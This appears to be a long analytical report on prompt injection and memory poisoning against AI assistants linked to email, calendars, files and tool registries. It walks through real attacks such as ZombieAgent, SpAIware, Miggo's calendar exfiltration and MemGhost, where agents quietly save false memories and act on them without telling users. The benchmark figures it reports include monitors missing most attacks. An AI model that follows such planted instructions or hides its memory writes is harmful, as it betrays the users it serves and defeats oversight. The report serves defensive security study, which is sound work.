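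*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, describes a bypass that uses the message notifications Gemini reads aloud on a phone. The old delay technique failed every time. By trial and error, the researcher worked out that Google's check probably compared the user's last remark with the question Gemini had just asked. The attack therefore made Gemini ask a harmless question along with a request for permission that the user could not hear or understand. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the check treated the answer as consent to the hidden request. This made nearly all the earlier effects possible again, and also allowed changes to Gemini's long-term memory, which the next section covers.

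SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had blocked the attacks. The bypass suggests that Nassi and colleagues overestimated the resources an attacker needs, though it does not directly refute their estimate because Google's defences were not the same five they had assumed. It also shows that confirmations protect the user only if the question the software records is the one the user answered.

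Criminals do not seem to have made much use of such attacks by August 2025. Engadget's report on that month's demonstration, *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, describes them as "exceedingly rare", though hard to defend against.

### When the assistant does the writing

In all these cases, the hostile text stayed in the item the outsider sent, usually with the outsider's name on it, but that name can disappear once the assistant starts to write.

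Suppose the stranger's email that Ruth's assistant read in March claims to come from a subcontractor's office and says that weekly cost summaries for one building site should also go to a new address. Ruth asks the assistant to go through her mail and update the project notes. The assistant adds this line to the notes: "Weekly cost summaries also go to the subcontractor's new address." In May, Ruth asks for that week's cost summary. The assistant checks the notes to see how the firm handles these summaries, takes the wage figures from the payroll file, and prepares a message to both addresses.

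In the mailbox, the request had a sender. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) lists what an assistant receives from Gmail, Microsoft and other common mail interfaces: the sender, recipient, subject, date, message identifier, body and attachments. Ruth's notes contain none of this unless the assistant copies it. Because the assistant saved the line with Ruth's credential, the file's history is also likely to name her as the editor. For a later session, this is worse than a missing record, because the available evidence suggests that the line came from Ruth, whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow.

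*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, separates two parts of this process. Provenance loss removes information about where a statement came from or how it was derived. Laundering occurs when the altered statement then appears to have more authority than its origin warrants. The survey draws on an earlier study, PASB, which found that agents can do this themselves when they summarize what they have read. All the changes it describes occur in Ruth's note. The assistant dropped the attribution to the email, turned a request into an established practice, and extended it from one site to every cost summary.

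This can happen even when the assistant works correctly. Notes are supposed to be shorter than their sources, and a good summary tends to leave out details like "according to an email from an address we have not dealt with before."

Provenance can be lost before the assistant writes to any service. When a session becomes too long for the model, many applications compress the earlier part into a summary and continue from it. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), which tested coding agents, contrasts this with a memory feature, which selects what to keep and so gives developers a point where they can add a check. The summariser has to process the whole conversation, and it merges the user's requests and outside content into one text. Ruth's assistant could read forty emails in the morning, compress them at noon, and write the notes in the afternoon from a summary that no longer distinguishes her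 instructions from the stranger's.

Better checks on incoming mail would help only a little. Mail systems use the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards to test whether a message comes from the domain it names. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* points out that a message can pass all three and still be hostile, because the attacker may own the domain, have broken into a real account, or have written text that somebody else forwards. A pass confirms the domain but doesn't show that a sentence in the message belongs in Ruth's notes.

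A further experiment suggests how much the missing record of origin matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 270 cases in which an agent saves a file or database record in one session and uses it in another. In one case, the agent summarises customer-support records, and the saved summary includes a request to upload an extra copy elsewhere. In the next session, the agent reads the summary, which doesn't show where the request came from, and uploads the copy. Across three agent products, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of runs. The researchers then added a system that restores the record of where saved content came from when the agent reads it, and has a separate reviewer comment on each action before the agent carries it out. The attack success rate fell to 10.9%, and the agents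 completed 87.5% of legitimate tasks, up from 79.6%.

These figures come from a harsher situation than Ruth's, because the attacker controls add-on skills in both sessions and can tell the agent to save the hostile text and later to use it. A stranger with an email address controls text only in the first session. The 10.9% also reflects both measures together. Each helped less on its own, so restored provenance accounts for only part of the improvement.

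Once the assistant has made a copy, deleting the email is not enough, because the line in Ruth's notes remains. Deleting the copy may not be enough either. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that in three command-line agents, the text of a memory file the agent had written remained in the session transcript even after somebody deleted the file.

### A calendar event that carries data out

An assistant that writes to a shared service can also pass information to an outsider without sending anything. Miggo, an application security company, demonstrated this with Gemini and Google Calendar in January 2026. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes the company's report at length.

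In an attack described in SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in the event's description. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini something like whether Saturday is free. Gemini then loads the relevant events, including that description, and follows the instructions. It summarises the victim's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, creates a new event, and writes the summary into its description. It tells the victim only that the slot is free. The attacker opens the new event and reads the summary.

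The last step depends on who can see the new event. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, wrote that the attacker could see it in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE writes "some". Neither gives a count. Malwarebytes mentions events that are visible to others in the organisation or to anyone with the invitation link. A stranger would therefore often get nothing, and the attacker is more likely to be a colleague or someone with access to a colleague's account. The victim also had to ask Gemini about the calendar, which people with a calendar assistant do routinely, although some accounts of the case stress that the victim did not have to do anything.

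Google confirmed the finding and has mitigated the flaw. The attack is still instructive because it came after the defences of 2025 and did not need the routes they had closed. In the earlier study, meeting titles were sent out in a web address, which a link filter can inspect. Here the data stayed inside Google Calendar, and the calendar's own sharing settings let the attacker read it. Miggo also emphasised that the user could plausibly have made the same request. People ask assistants to summarise a day and put the result in an event, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording has little to detect. Eliyahu recommends, among other things, tracking where data came from, which in this case would have shown that the request came from the sender of an invitation.

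Ruth's firm has a similar channel in its notes folder, where outside partners can open some of the files. One of these files could contain an instruction to add this month's staffing costs to it. Ruth has allowed the assistant to edit that file, so it could add the figures, and a partner could read them the next day. An approval step for outgoing mail would not apply, because no email leaves the firm.

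### Mail, calendars and files compared

The three kinds of store differ in ways that affect both halves of the loop.

| | Mail | Calendar | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put text there | Anyone with the address, if the message passes the spam filter | Anyone with the address, if the settings allow it | People with editing access, or anyone who can share a new file with the user |
| What an ordinary question brings in | The messages that the assistant lists or opens | The events in the period in question, often with descriptions and attendees | The files that a search finds or the user names |
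| How long the text matters | Until deletion, though newer mail soon buries it | Until deletion, though questions about coming days miss past events | Until deletion or overwriting, often for as long as the project lasts |
| Who else sees what the assistant writes | Nobody for a draft, the recipients for a sent message | Guests, and people who can see the calendar | Everyone with access to the file or folder |

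The calendar is probably the most vulnerable of the three to an attack by an outsider. Strangers can often write to it, and when the user asks about their week, the assistant reads many events at once, including ones the user has never opened. Anything the assistant adds to the calendar may be visible to others immediately. Email is just as open to strangers, but a hostile message is one among hundreds, and the assistant may read only a few of them in full.

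Files are harder for a stranger to reach, and people ask about them less often. Nassi and colleagues score a question about recent documents as 1, an infrequent action, and a question about mail or meetings as 2. With the other scores unchanged, this lowers the average from 2.5 to 2.3, which moves the likelihood from "very likely" to "likely" and the risk from critical to very high. The scoring covers only text that an outsider puts in the file, not the assistant's own notes, which a later session may open to learn how the user wants things done. Text that arrives by email can end up in a file, where it no longer has a sender or a short useful life.

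Company-wide search reduces these differences. Some business assistants search mail, calendars and documents together to answer one question, so a session can bring in an old file that nobody asked for by name. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) describes such a case in Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, two Google products for organisations. Researchers at Noma Labs found that an indirect prompt injection could expose company data from Gmail, Calendar and Docs, and Google patched the flaw after they reported it.

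## How connected content enters the assistant's memory and changes later decisions

A line from an email in the assistant's memory can affect an answer even if nobody asks about that email again. Ruth can open and read her notes folder, but she is much less likely to read the assistant's memory.

Suppose Ruth receives an email that appears to come from the firm's scaffolding supplier and gives a new bank account number. When she asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail, it lists the email among a dozen others and also saves a memory that the supplier's invoices should now be paid into the new account. Three weeks later, she asks for a list of the payments due on Friday. The account number is already in the model's context, so the assistant puts it on the list without searching the mailbox. If the email was fraudulent and Ruth pays from the list, the money goes to the fraudster.

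The attack works only if the assistant saves something when Ruth only wanted a summary, Ruth doesn't notice, and a later session uses the saved line. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind on ChatGPT, and three studies from 2026 measured parts of the process on other assistants. Their results appear to conflict, because most attempts succeeded in one study, while agents in another rarely let outside content change their own instruction files.

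### Early attacks on ChatGPT's memory

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature, Johann Rehberger reported that outside content could write to it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a chat that refers to a Google document in a connected Drive account. The document listed things to remember. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used them in a new chat. An uploaded image could also write to memory, and Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

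Web pages were harder to exploit because ChatGPT read the hostile page but did not save anything to memory. Rehberger then found two workarounds that succeeded some of the time. OpenAI had evidently protected browsing before it protected documents and images. It closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger then combined false memories with a way to send data out. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page plants a memory with instructions for ChatGPT to hide every message and reply in the address of an invisible image, which sends them to an outside server. ChatGPT loaded its memories into each new chat, so the leak continued after the user left the page. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, about three months after Rehberger reported the full attack. The fix blocked the image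 route, but web pages and documents could still write memories, and Rehberger advised users to review theirs regularly.

### ZombieAgent

A year later, OpenAI had also restricted the path into memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes two restrictions that the security company's researcher Zvika Babo encountered. If ChatGPT used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in the same chat, so it could not save anything from a hostile email it had just read through Gmail. ChatGPT also refused to open an attacker's web address if the address came from memory, which made a leak like SpAIware's much harder.

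The first restriction stopped a chat from using memory after it had used a connector, but a chat could still use memory first and then a connector. The restriction also didn't cover files that the user gave to ChatGPT directly, so instructions in such a file could still create, change or delete memories.

Babo's attack uses both gaps. The attacker sends the victim a file with instructions that look legitimate, and the victim shares it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT then saves two rules to memory. Under the first, it must open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user writes anything, and follow the instructions there. Under the second, it must save any sensitive information the user mentions. In every later chat, ChatGPT loads the rules, fetches the email through the Gmail connector, carries out the attacker's task, and only then answers the user.

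The memory therefore contained little more than a pointer to the mailbox, but that pointer allowed the attacker's email to take effect without a relevant question from the user. The pointer also got around the second restriction, because the attacker's web addresses were in the email and not in memory. An attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject, without editing the memory again.

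SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes the attack as needing no user interaction, which is roughly true of a simpler version in which ChatGPT leaks data as soon as it reads a hostile email during an ordinary Gmail request. The version that uses memory needed the victim to share the file once. Radware told OpenAI that an improved variant had worked every time, but doesn't say how many times it was tried.

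Radware also altered a medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice. This kind of damage can happen without any data leaving the account, so blocking outbound data would not prevent it.

Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Neither Radware nor SecurityWeek explains what OpenAI changed. OpenAI's current documentation, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, describes only the restrictions mentioned earlier for particular apps and sources, not a general separation of connectors and memory.

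A restriction by source is more convenient than a ban for the whole chat because it lets ChatGPT learn from a calendar while ignoring a more sensitive service. But a restriction by source cannot separate the accountant's email from a stranger's, since both come from Gmail.

Users can now check the result more easily. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that the June 2026 version writes a summary of what it has stored, which the user can read and correct at any time. Ruth could spot the supplier's new account there if she looked and remembered the old one.

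### Emails written by a trained model

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* introduces WhisperBench, a July 2026 benchmark that is the closest experiment to Ruth's scaffolding email. Each of its 108 cases consists of an inbox with ordinary messages and one hostile email, a false memory that the attacker wants to plant, and a later question whose answer that memory should affect. The agent uses an ordinary mail tool to fetch the messages from a real mail server in an isolated environment. It then receives the question in a new session, without the email.

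An attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false memory, its reply does not reveal this, and the later answer changes as the attacker intended. The attacker can send one email and gets no feedback from the victim's assistant.

The researchers' method, MemGhost, therefore trains a small language model to write the emails by testing them on a simulated assistant. For a given false memory, the model drafts an email and the simulated assistant processes it. Another model then scores whether the assistant saved the memory and whether its reply revealed the attack. Over many rounds, training favours the drafts that score well. A draft scores much higher if the assistant saves the text in a file that loads every session than if it saves it only in a dated log that later sessions have to search. After training, the model can write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

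The researchers trained on 52 cases and tested on the other 56. In background runs, which the assistant starts by itself, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of the test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. On an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4%.

Handwritten attacks did far worse. The researchers tried five, including a plain request to save something silently and fake messages that the current task was complete. None succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 4.6 told the user about the attempt every time. Other models were more vulnerable, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, where the plain request succeeded in 78.6% of background runs. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 have evidently learned to resist text that looks like an attack, but MemGhost's emails read like routine updates that a helpful assistant would note down.

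The attack also worked on systems that didn't closely resemble the simulated assistant. In background runs with GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, two other personal agents. When the researchers replaced the memory files of OpenClaw and Hermes with Mem0, a database that the agent has to search, the attack succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both. Using a memory that doesn't load by default therefore offered little protection here. However, each later question was written to concern the planted memory, which made the memory easier to find by searching.

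The way the benchmark's cases were selected raises the rates. The researchers started with 200 candidate cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only those that changed the later answer. The 87.5% measures how reliably an email can plant a false memory already known to change this model's answer. An arbitrary false memory would more often have no effect. The test also begins after the email has passed the spam filter, and every run starts with a fresh workspace that contains little else for the agent to remember.

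### User-driven and background runs

A personal agent can check mail because the user asks, or because a scheduler starts it at regular intervals. In a scheduled run, the user typically sees a message only when the agent finds something worth reporting. WhisperBench covers both situations:

| Model | Saved, background | Full success, background | Saved, user-driven | Full success, user-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
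| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

All percentages are shares of the 56 test cases. Every model was safer when a person had asked for the summary, but usually not because it saved fewer false memories. GPT-5.4 saved the false memory almost equally often either way, but it was more likely to mention the save when replying to a person, and the benchmark then counts the attack as a failure. Sonnet 4.6 is the main exception, since it also saved the memory much less often when a person had asked.

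MiniMax-M2.5 has the largest gap because it tends to include its reasoning in the reply, including the part about saving the memory. The researchers point out that this untidy output paradoxically helps expose the attack, which is harder to notice when an agent works quietly. As developers train agents to be less talkative, users may lose one of their few chances to notice it.

Commercial assistants are moving towards background runs too. OpenAI says eligible ChatGPT users can now create a task that starts when a new Gmail message arrives. The task pauses if an action needs approval. A stranger who sends an email therefore also decides when the session runs. The source restrictions described above would determine whether the session can save a memory from the email.

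### Defences against hidden memory updates

The researchers tried three existing defences against MemGhost, each at a different point:

- DataSentinel, which screens incoming emails, missed 91.59% of the hostile ones.
- Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory in 49.07% of cases.
- AgentDoG, which reviews the complete record of a run, missed 93.46% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the Claude Code SDK agent.

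*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* gives no denominators for these figures and no false-alarm rates. Most of the figures fit totals of 107 or 108, so they seem to include the cases MemGhost was trained on, which would favour the attacker somewhat.

The researchers got better results with a much simpler method: adding a sentence to the user's request that told the agent to report what it had checked and what it had done.

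| Agent and model | Full success, ordinary request | Full success, with report | Saved anyway, with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |

On OpenClaw, full success fell from 42 of the 56 cases to one. But the agent still saved the false memory in 38 of them, so the sentence did more to expose the attack than to prevent it. Ruth would still have to read the report, recognise the supplier's new account as suspicious and delete the memory. The researchers tested the sentence only in user-driven runs. Background runs have no user message to add it to, although a standing instruction might have the same effect.

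### What agents do with a rule they have kept

MemHarmBench, published in November 2026, concentrates on what happens after the save. Wang and colleagues ran the 192 of its 288 cases that hide a rule in outside content three times on each of the four combinations of agent and model. The adoption rates given earlier, from 59.38% to 76.39%, cover only the rules that the agents had retained. The study's counts also allow a rate over all 576 attempts per combination, if an attempt without a retained rule counts as a failure:

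| Agent and model | Rule retained | Adopted, of retained | Adopted, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Claude Code looks clearly safer in the middle column, but with GPT-5 it also kept the most rules, and over all attempts it did no better than OpenClaw with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both models date from 2025. GPT-5 also judged the results, including its own.

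The earlier figure of 55.71% has a similar limit. It is the share of eligible runs in which the agent adopted the rule, completed the task and showed no anomaly. A run was eligible if the agent had retained the rule and the later session had produced a clear result. Anomalies include loops, contradictions and series of useless actions, but obeying a harmful rule doesn't count as one by itself. The figure therefore shows that the work looked orderly, though a user who knew the right value could still have spotted the wrong one.

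Attacks that change a single value were the hardest to see. When attackers tried to alter a protected setting in a maintenance plan, agents adopted the attacker's value in 85.18% of eligible runs, and nearly all of those runs were complete and free of anomalies. When attackers tried to disrupt an operation by changing the permitted number of attempts, agents adopted the value in only 35.43%, and 30.66% of the runs showed an anomaly.

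Wang and colleagues also measured how long a planted rule lasts. They exposed Claude Code once to a rule that favoured one option in a ranking, then had it work through four sessions on unrelated records. They tested copies of its memory on the same ranking task before these sessions, after two of them and after all four.

| Model | Adoption at once | After two sessions | After four sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
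| GPT-5 | 35.0% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 25.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

These are shares of all 120 cases per model. Among the cases where the agent retained the rule at the start, adoption fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. With each model, the agent lost eight rules from memory over the four sessions. Agents may well have followed the surviving rules about as often as before, in which case the decline comes from lost rules rather than growing caution. Four sessions is a short time for an assistant that someone uses every day.

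Relevance made a bigger difference than time. In another set of cases, Wang and colleagues changed only the description of the option the attacker wanted to promote. When the description matched what the user was looking for, OpenClaw with GPT-5 retained the rule in 60% of cases and followed it in 45%. When it did not match, the rates were 30% and 20%. An attacker who knows roughly what Ruth's firm buys therefore has an advantage over one who sends the same text to everybody.

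The text can also arrive in an image. Claude Code, running the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, viewed images of web pages, some of which contained a seller's request to remember a preference for its product. In a later session, the agent ranked that product first in 40.0% of 240 cases, compared with 2.5% after images without the request. The rate was 42.5% when the same request appeared as ordinary text, so a filter that checks only text would miss an attack that is nearly as effective.

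### Instruction files that already contain an attack

*Bad Memory*, the study of July 2026 by Gadgil and colleagues, starts even later on the path, with hostile rules that the researchers had put into the agents' files themselves. They ran each combination of model and rule ten times in a single session:

| Model | Exposed the login key | Installed the vulnerable package | Recommended the credit card |
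|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

No model resisted all three rules. The columns don't show which aim is easiest in general, because each rule was in a different file. The rule about the login key was in a file that loads automatically, while the other two were in files the agent had to open.

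An attacker does not always need the agent to save anything. Gadgil and colleagues point out that people share instruction files in public collections, and anyone who copies one adopts every rule in it. They also cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files directly. Anthropic has since blocked that method of attack.

In a second experiment, the agent worked on a related task, an unrelated task, and then another related task, with the same rule in place throughout. Haiku 4.5 exposed the login key in six of ten first sessions and in all ten last sessions. It had written the harmful code into one of the project's programs in the first session, then found that code in the last session and treated it as the normal way to do things. Deleting the original rule would no longer have been enough to stop the attack, because the agent's own code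 now contained it too.

The installation rate for the vulnerable package fell from eight in ten to one in ten for both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 because the package was already on the machine, not because security had improved.

Models also differed in whether they removed harmful rules. GPT-5.2 removed the login-key rule in all ten sequences and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both added their own rules against exposing secrets. The two Claude models never removed the login-key rule. GPT-5.2 deleted the credit-card rule in five of ten sequences, Haiku 4.5 in four, Opus 4.7 in one and GPT-5.5 in none. A model that edits its own instructions can remove an attack, but it can also move a harmful rule to a more prominent file, as GPT-5.2 did with the package rule.

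A crude attack can cause a subtler one that follows it to fail. Opus 4.7 installed the package in seven of ten sequences when the credit-card rule came first, but in none when the login-key rule came first. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from three to none. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that an obviously malicious rule makes the stronger models more suspicious of what they read next.

### Why the studies differ

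The wording of the attack explains much of the apparent conflict. Gadgil and colleagues found that simple attempts from outside did not readily change an agent's files, and WhisperBench found the same for handwritten emails against GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. WhisperBench reported high success rates only after its researchers had trained a model to write the emails. Gadgil and colleagues didn't try anything comparable and don't say how many early attempts they made, so their failure shows that simple attacks are difficult but is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

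The target file also matters. An agent like OpenClaw keeps files for facts about the user and things to remember, and adding a supplier's new account to one of them is a normal task. CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md contain instructions for the agent, so a stranger's text is less appropriate there. A lack of permission probably didn't stop the agents from writing to them, since one file in the test workspace contained instructions to save anything useful immediately and never ask first. Gadgil and colleagues suspect that the agents treat these files as more privileged than ordinary content.

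MemHarmBench used fixed templates without any training, and its agents still retained between 75.0% and 91.7% of the rules. They did so mainly because the user asked them to adopt the convention in the imported material and confirm that they had done so. An agent that saved nothing got a second chance. In WhisperBench, the user only wanted a summary of the mail, so the reason to save something had to come from the email itself.

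The last difference is the denominator. The table gives the comparable steps, with the WhisperBench figures for background runs on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6:

| | WhisperBench | MemHarmBench | Gadgil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the text gets into the store | The agent saves it from an email | The agent saves it at the user's request | The researchers put it there |
| Stored, of all attempts | 96.4% and 73.2% | 75.0% to 91.7% | 100% by design |
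| Effective, of those stored | About 91% and 98% | 59.4% to 76.4% | 44% on average, from 0% to 100% |
| Effective, of all attempts | 87.5% and 71.4% | 49.5% to 62.5% | Not measured |

WhisperBench has the highest rates in the third row partly because its researchers had discarded the false memories that did not work. Gadgil and colleagues report the lowest average because they included a rule that any careful model should refuse. WhisperBench agents showed the same refusal with false memories about cybersecurity, which they saved as readily as other false memories but acted on less often. XSPI-Bench, which measured each step separately, found that planted preferences worked in only 6.8% of all attempts, whereas agents in MemHarmBench followed 53% of the preference rules they had retained. Much of that gap is probably because the MemHarmBench agents were asked to adopt the rules.

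Ruth's requests therefore affect how carefully a stranger has to prepare an attack. If she asks for a summary of her mail, the stranger probably needs an email as carefully prepared as MemGhost's. If she asks the assistant to learn from old emails how the firm handles its invoices, she has invited it to save rules from whatever it finds there, and a plain sentence about the supplier's new account may be enough.

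## Tool state shared between sessions and accounts

Ruth can open the assistant's memory and find the supplier's account number there. The programs behind her connectors also keep data, but she can't view most of it. Her Google permissions don't directly govern this data either. If a connector saves a copy of calendar search results, Google checks who may see the original events, but only the connector's code controls who receives the copy.

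This tool storage comes in several kinds:

| Kind | What it is | How it can reach a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A list that links each tool's name to the program that runs when the model calls it | The session calls the name and gets whatever program the list gives |
| Cache | Saved answers, so that the connector need not ask the service again | The session makes a matching request and receives the saved answer |
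| Serialised object | A program's working data, written to disk | The program loads it after a restart, before anyone asks for anything |
| Package service | An internal store from which computing environments download software | The session installs a package or reads the details attached to it |
| Database | The connector's own records, such as half-finished jobs | A tool call looks up a record |

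Ruth could delete a hostile email, the line in her notes and the memory, and a cached copy might still reach her next session.

### Three boundaries

Tool state can pass between two sessions of one user, between two users, or between two organisations. Within one user's account, sharing is often intentional. Ruth, for example, may start a long price comparison on Monday and want to continue it on Thursday. But if the assistant also read something hostile on Monday, or something private that doesn't belong in Thursday's work, the shared state could carry that over too.

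People who use the same assistant can disagree about what it should share between them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose members use the same agent. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent writes the methods that worked into a common knowledge base. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise those entries and reveal an unpublished line of research. The agent saves whatever improves its performance and cannot tell which parts the first user would want to keep private.

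Hardly anyone wants data shared between organisations. Ruth's firm and a competitor may well use the same connector on the same machines, with only software separating their data.

A small design decision often determines who can receive a piece of tool state. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to "list the overdue invoices" and the connector caches the answer. If the connector stores the answer under Ruth's user name, only her own sessions can receive it. If it uses her firm's name, her colleagues' sessions can receive it too. If it uses only the wording of the request, the next firm that makes the same request will receive Ruth's invoices.

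### The Asana incident

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which sells software for planning teamwork, released an MCP server that let customers reach their projects from AI assistants. On 4 June it found a bug that could have exposed information from one organisation's account to other users of the server. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, the bug seems to have been there since the release, so the exposure may have lasted almost five weeks. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, within the limits of the user's permissions.

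The Asana incident came from a fault in ordinary server code, not from prompt injection or a hacker, so even a model that resisted every hostile instruction would not have prevented it. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, notes that Asana's incident report doesn't explain the coding error, so misfiled cache data is only one possible cause.

UpGuard writes that nothing indicates anyone viewed another company's data. This is weak reassurance for a connector, because an assistant can fetch twenty tasks to write one sentence without the user seeing them.

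Asana took the server offline, and IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status notices, shows that it returned on 17 June. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Asana also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else. That is hard to do thoroughly after an assistant has used the data, because another firm's task list could be in a chat transcript, a saved memory or a summary in somebody's notes, none of which Asana controls.

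### Persistent semantic entities

Asana's bug could give one customer another's data. A shared tool registry can also carry over behaviour. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. One agent registers a tool called "normalize_data" and sets it to write dates with the year first. Later, a second agent calls a tool by that name, expecting the American order of month, day and year. It gets the first agent's format, and its analysis goes wrong even though the log shows only a successful tool call.

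Wang calls such a leftover a persistent semantic entity and defines it by three functions, (N, T, P):

- Name binding, N, links a name to a handler, the program that runs when someone calls the name.
- Event triggering, T, links an event to the names that it activates. An error or a restart can therefore set off a handler that nobody called.
- Propagation, P, takes a name and the context in which it is active, and gives the further names and contexts that it affects.

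The entity persists if, for some name s and two different contexts c₁ and c₂,

(s, c₂) ∈ P(s, c₁)

In words, a name bound in one context has an effect in another, although nobody explicitly passed anything between them. For Ruth, s might be the tool that formats her reports, and c₁ and c₂ might be her sessions on Monday and Thursday.

Wang built a test platform with a registry and an event system and planted false facts, preferences, instructions and styles of speech in it. This content reached the model through text at the start of its context, tools that had taken over a legitimate name, or response rules triggered by a keyword. A run counted as contaminated if the answer reflected the planted content, as judged by another model in the main tests. Across 20 models, the share of contaminated runs ranged from 20% to 100%, with a median of 70%. The share also varied by task, and for the same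 method it was 98.9% in security analyses but only 27.8% in code recommendations.

Wang compared the three mechanisms by switching each on and off in 313 valid runs on two small models. With name binding alone, contamination was 95% on Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 45% on Llama-3.1-8B. Every combination without name binding gave 0%. Wang concedes that the design partly explains the zeros, because removing the name also removes the way in for the planted content. Event triggering and propagation added almost nothing, which is a more informative result. On the Gemini model, propagation lowered the rate to 70%.

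Contamination barely changed how often agents completed their tasks. In a separate set of 6,000 runs, agents completed 74.7% of tasks with a fresh registry and 74.4% and 74.6% with the mechanisms on, although their outputs drifted by about 5%. A developer who checks only whether tasks succeed would not notice the contamination.

Wang also planted content in Llama-3.1-8B and asked about it again after ten turns of unrelated conversation, with ten runs for each figure:

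| Planted content | Contaminated at the start | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that contradicts common knowledge | 0% | 0% |
| A preference | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction | 100% | 100% |
| A style of signing off | 90% | 10% |

This order is nearly the reverse of the one in XSPI-Bench, where false facts succeeded most often and preferences least. The choice of facts probably explains the difference. A model can reject Wang's example, that the capital of France is Lyon, because its training data contradicts it, but that data gives it no way to check a particular firm's delivery dates or supplier accounts. A planted preference for one programming language meets little opposition if the user has no criteria of their own, whereas the preferences in XSPI-Bench had to override criteria the user already had. Wang's result for facts also did not hold on every model, since two versions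 of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-coder kept repeating the false ones.

Wang's experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the specific contamination rates. The ten turns took place in one conversation, so they do not show that anything persists after a session ends. Llama-3.1-8B had a contamination rate of 100% under one protocol and 50% under another, and Wang advises readers to treat the rates as relative. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

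The paper's main example from existing software is also hypothetical. AutoGPT, an early agent program, accepted plugins that could run any code and register commands, and it could save its state to disk. A hostile plugin could therefore take over the name of a legitimate command and return after each restart. Wang based this scenario on the documentation, did not run it, and does not claim that it happened.

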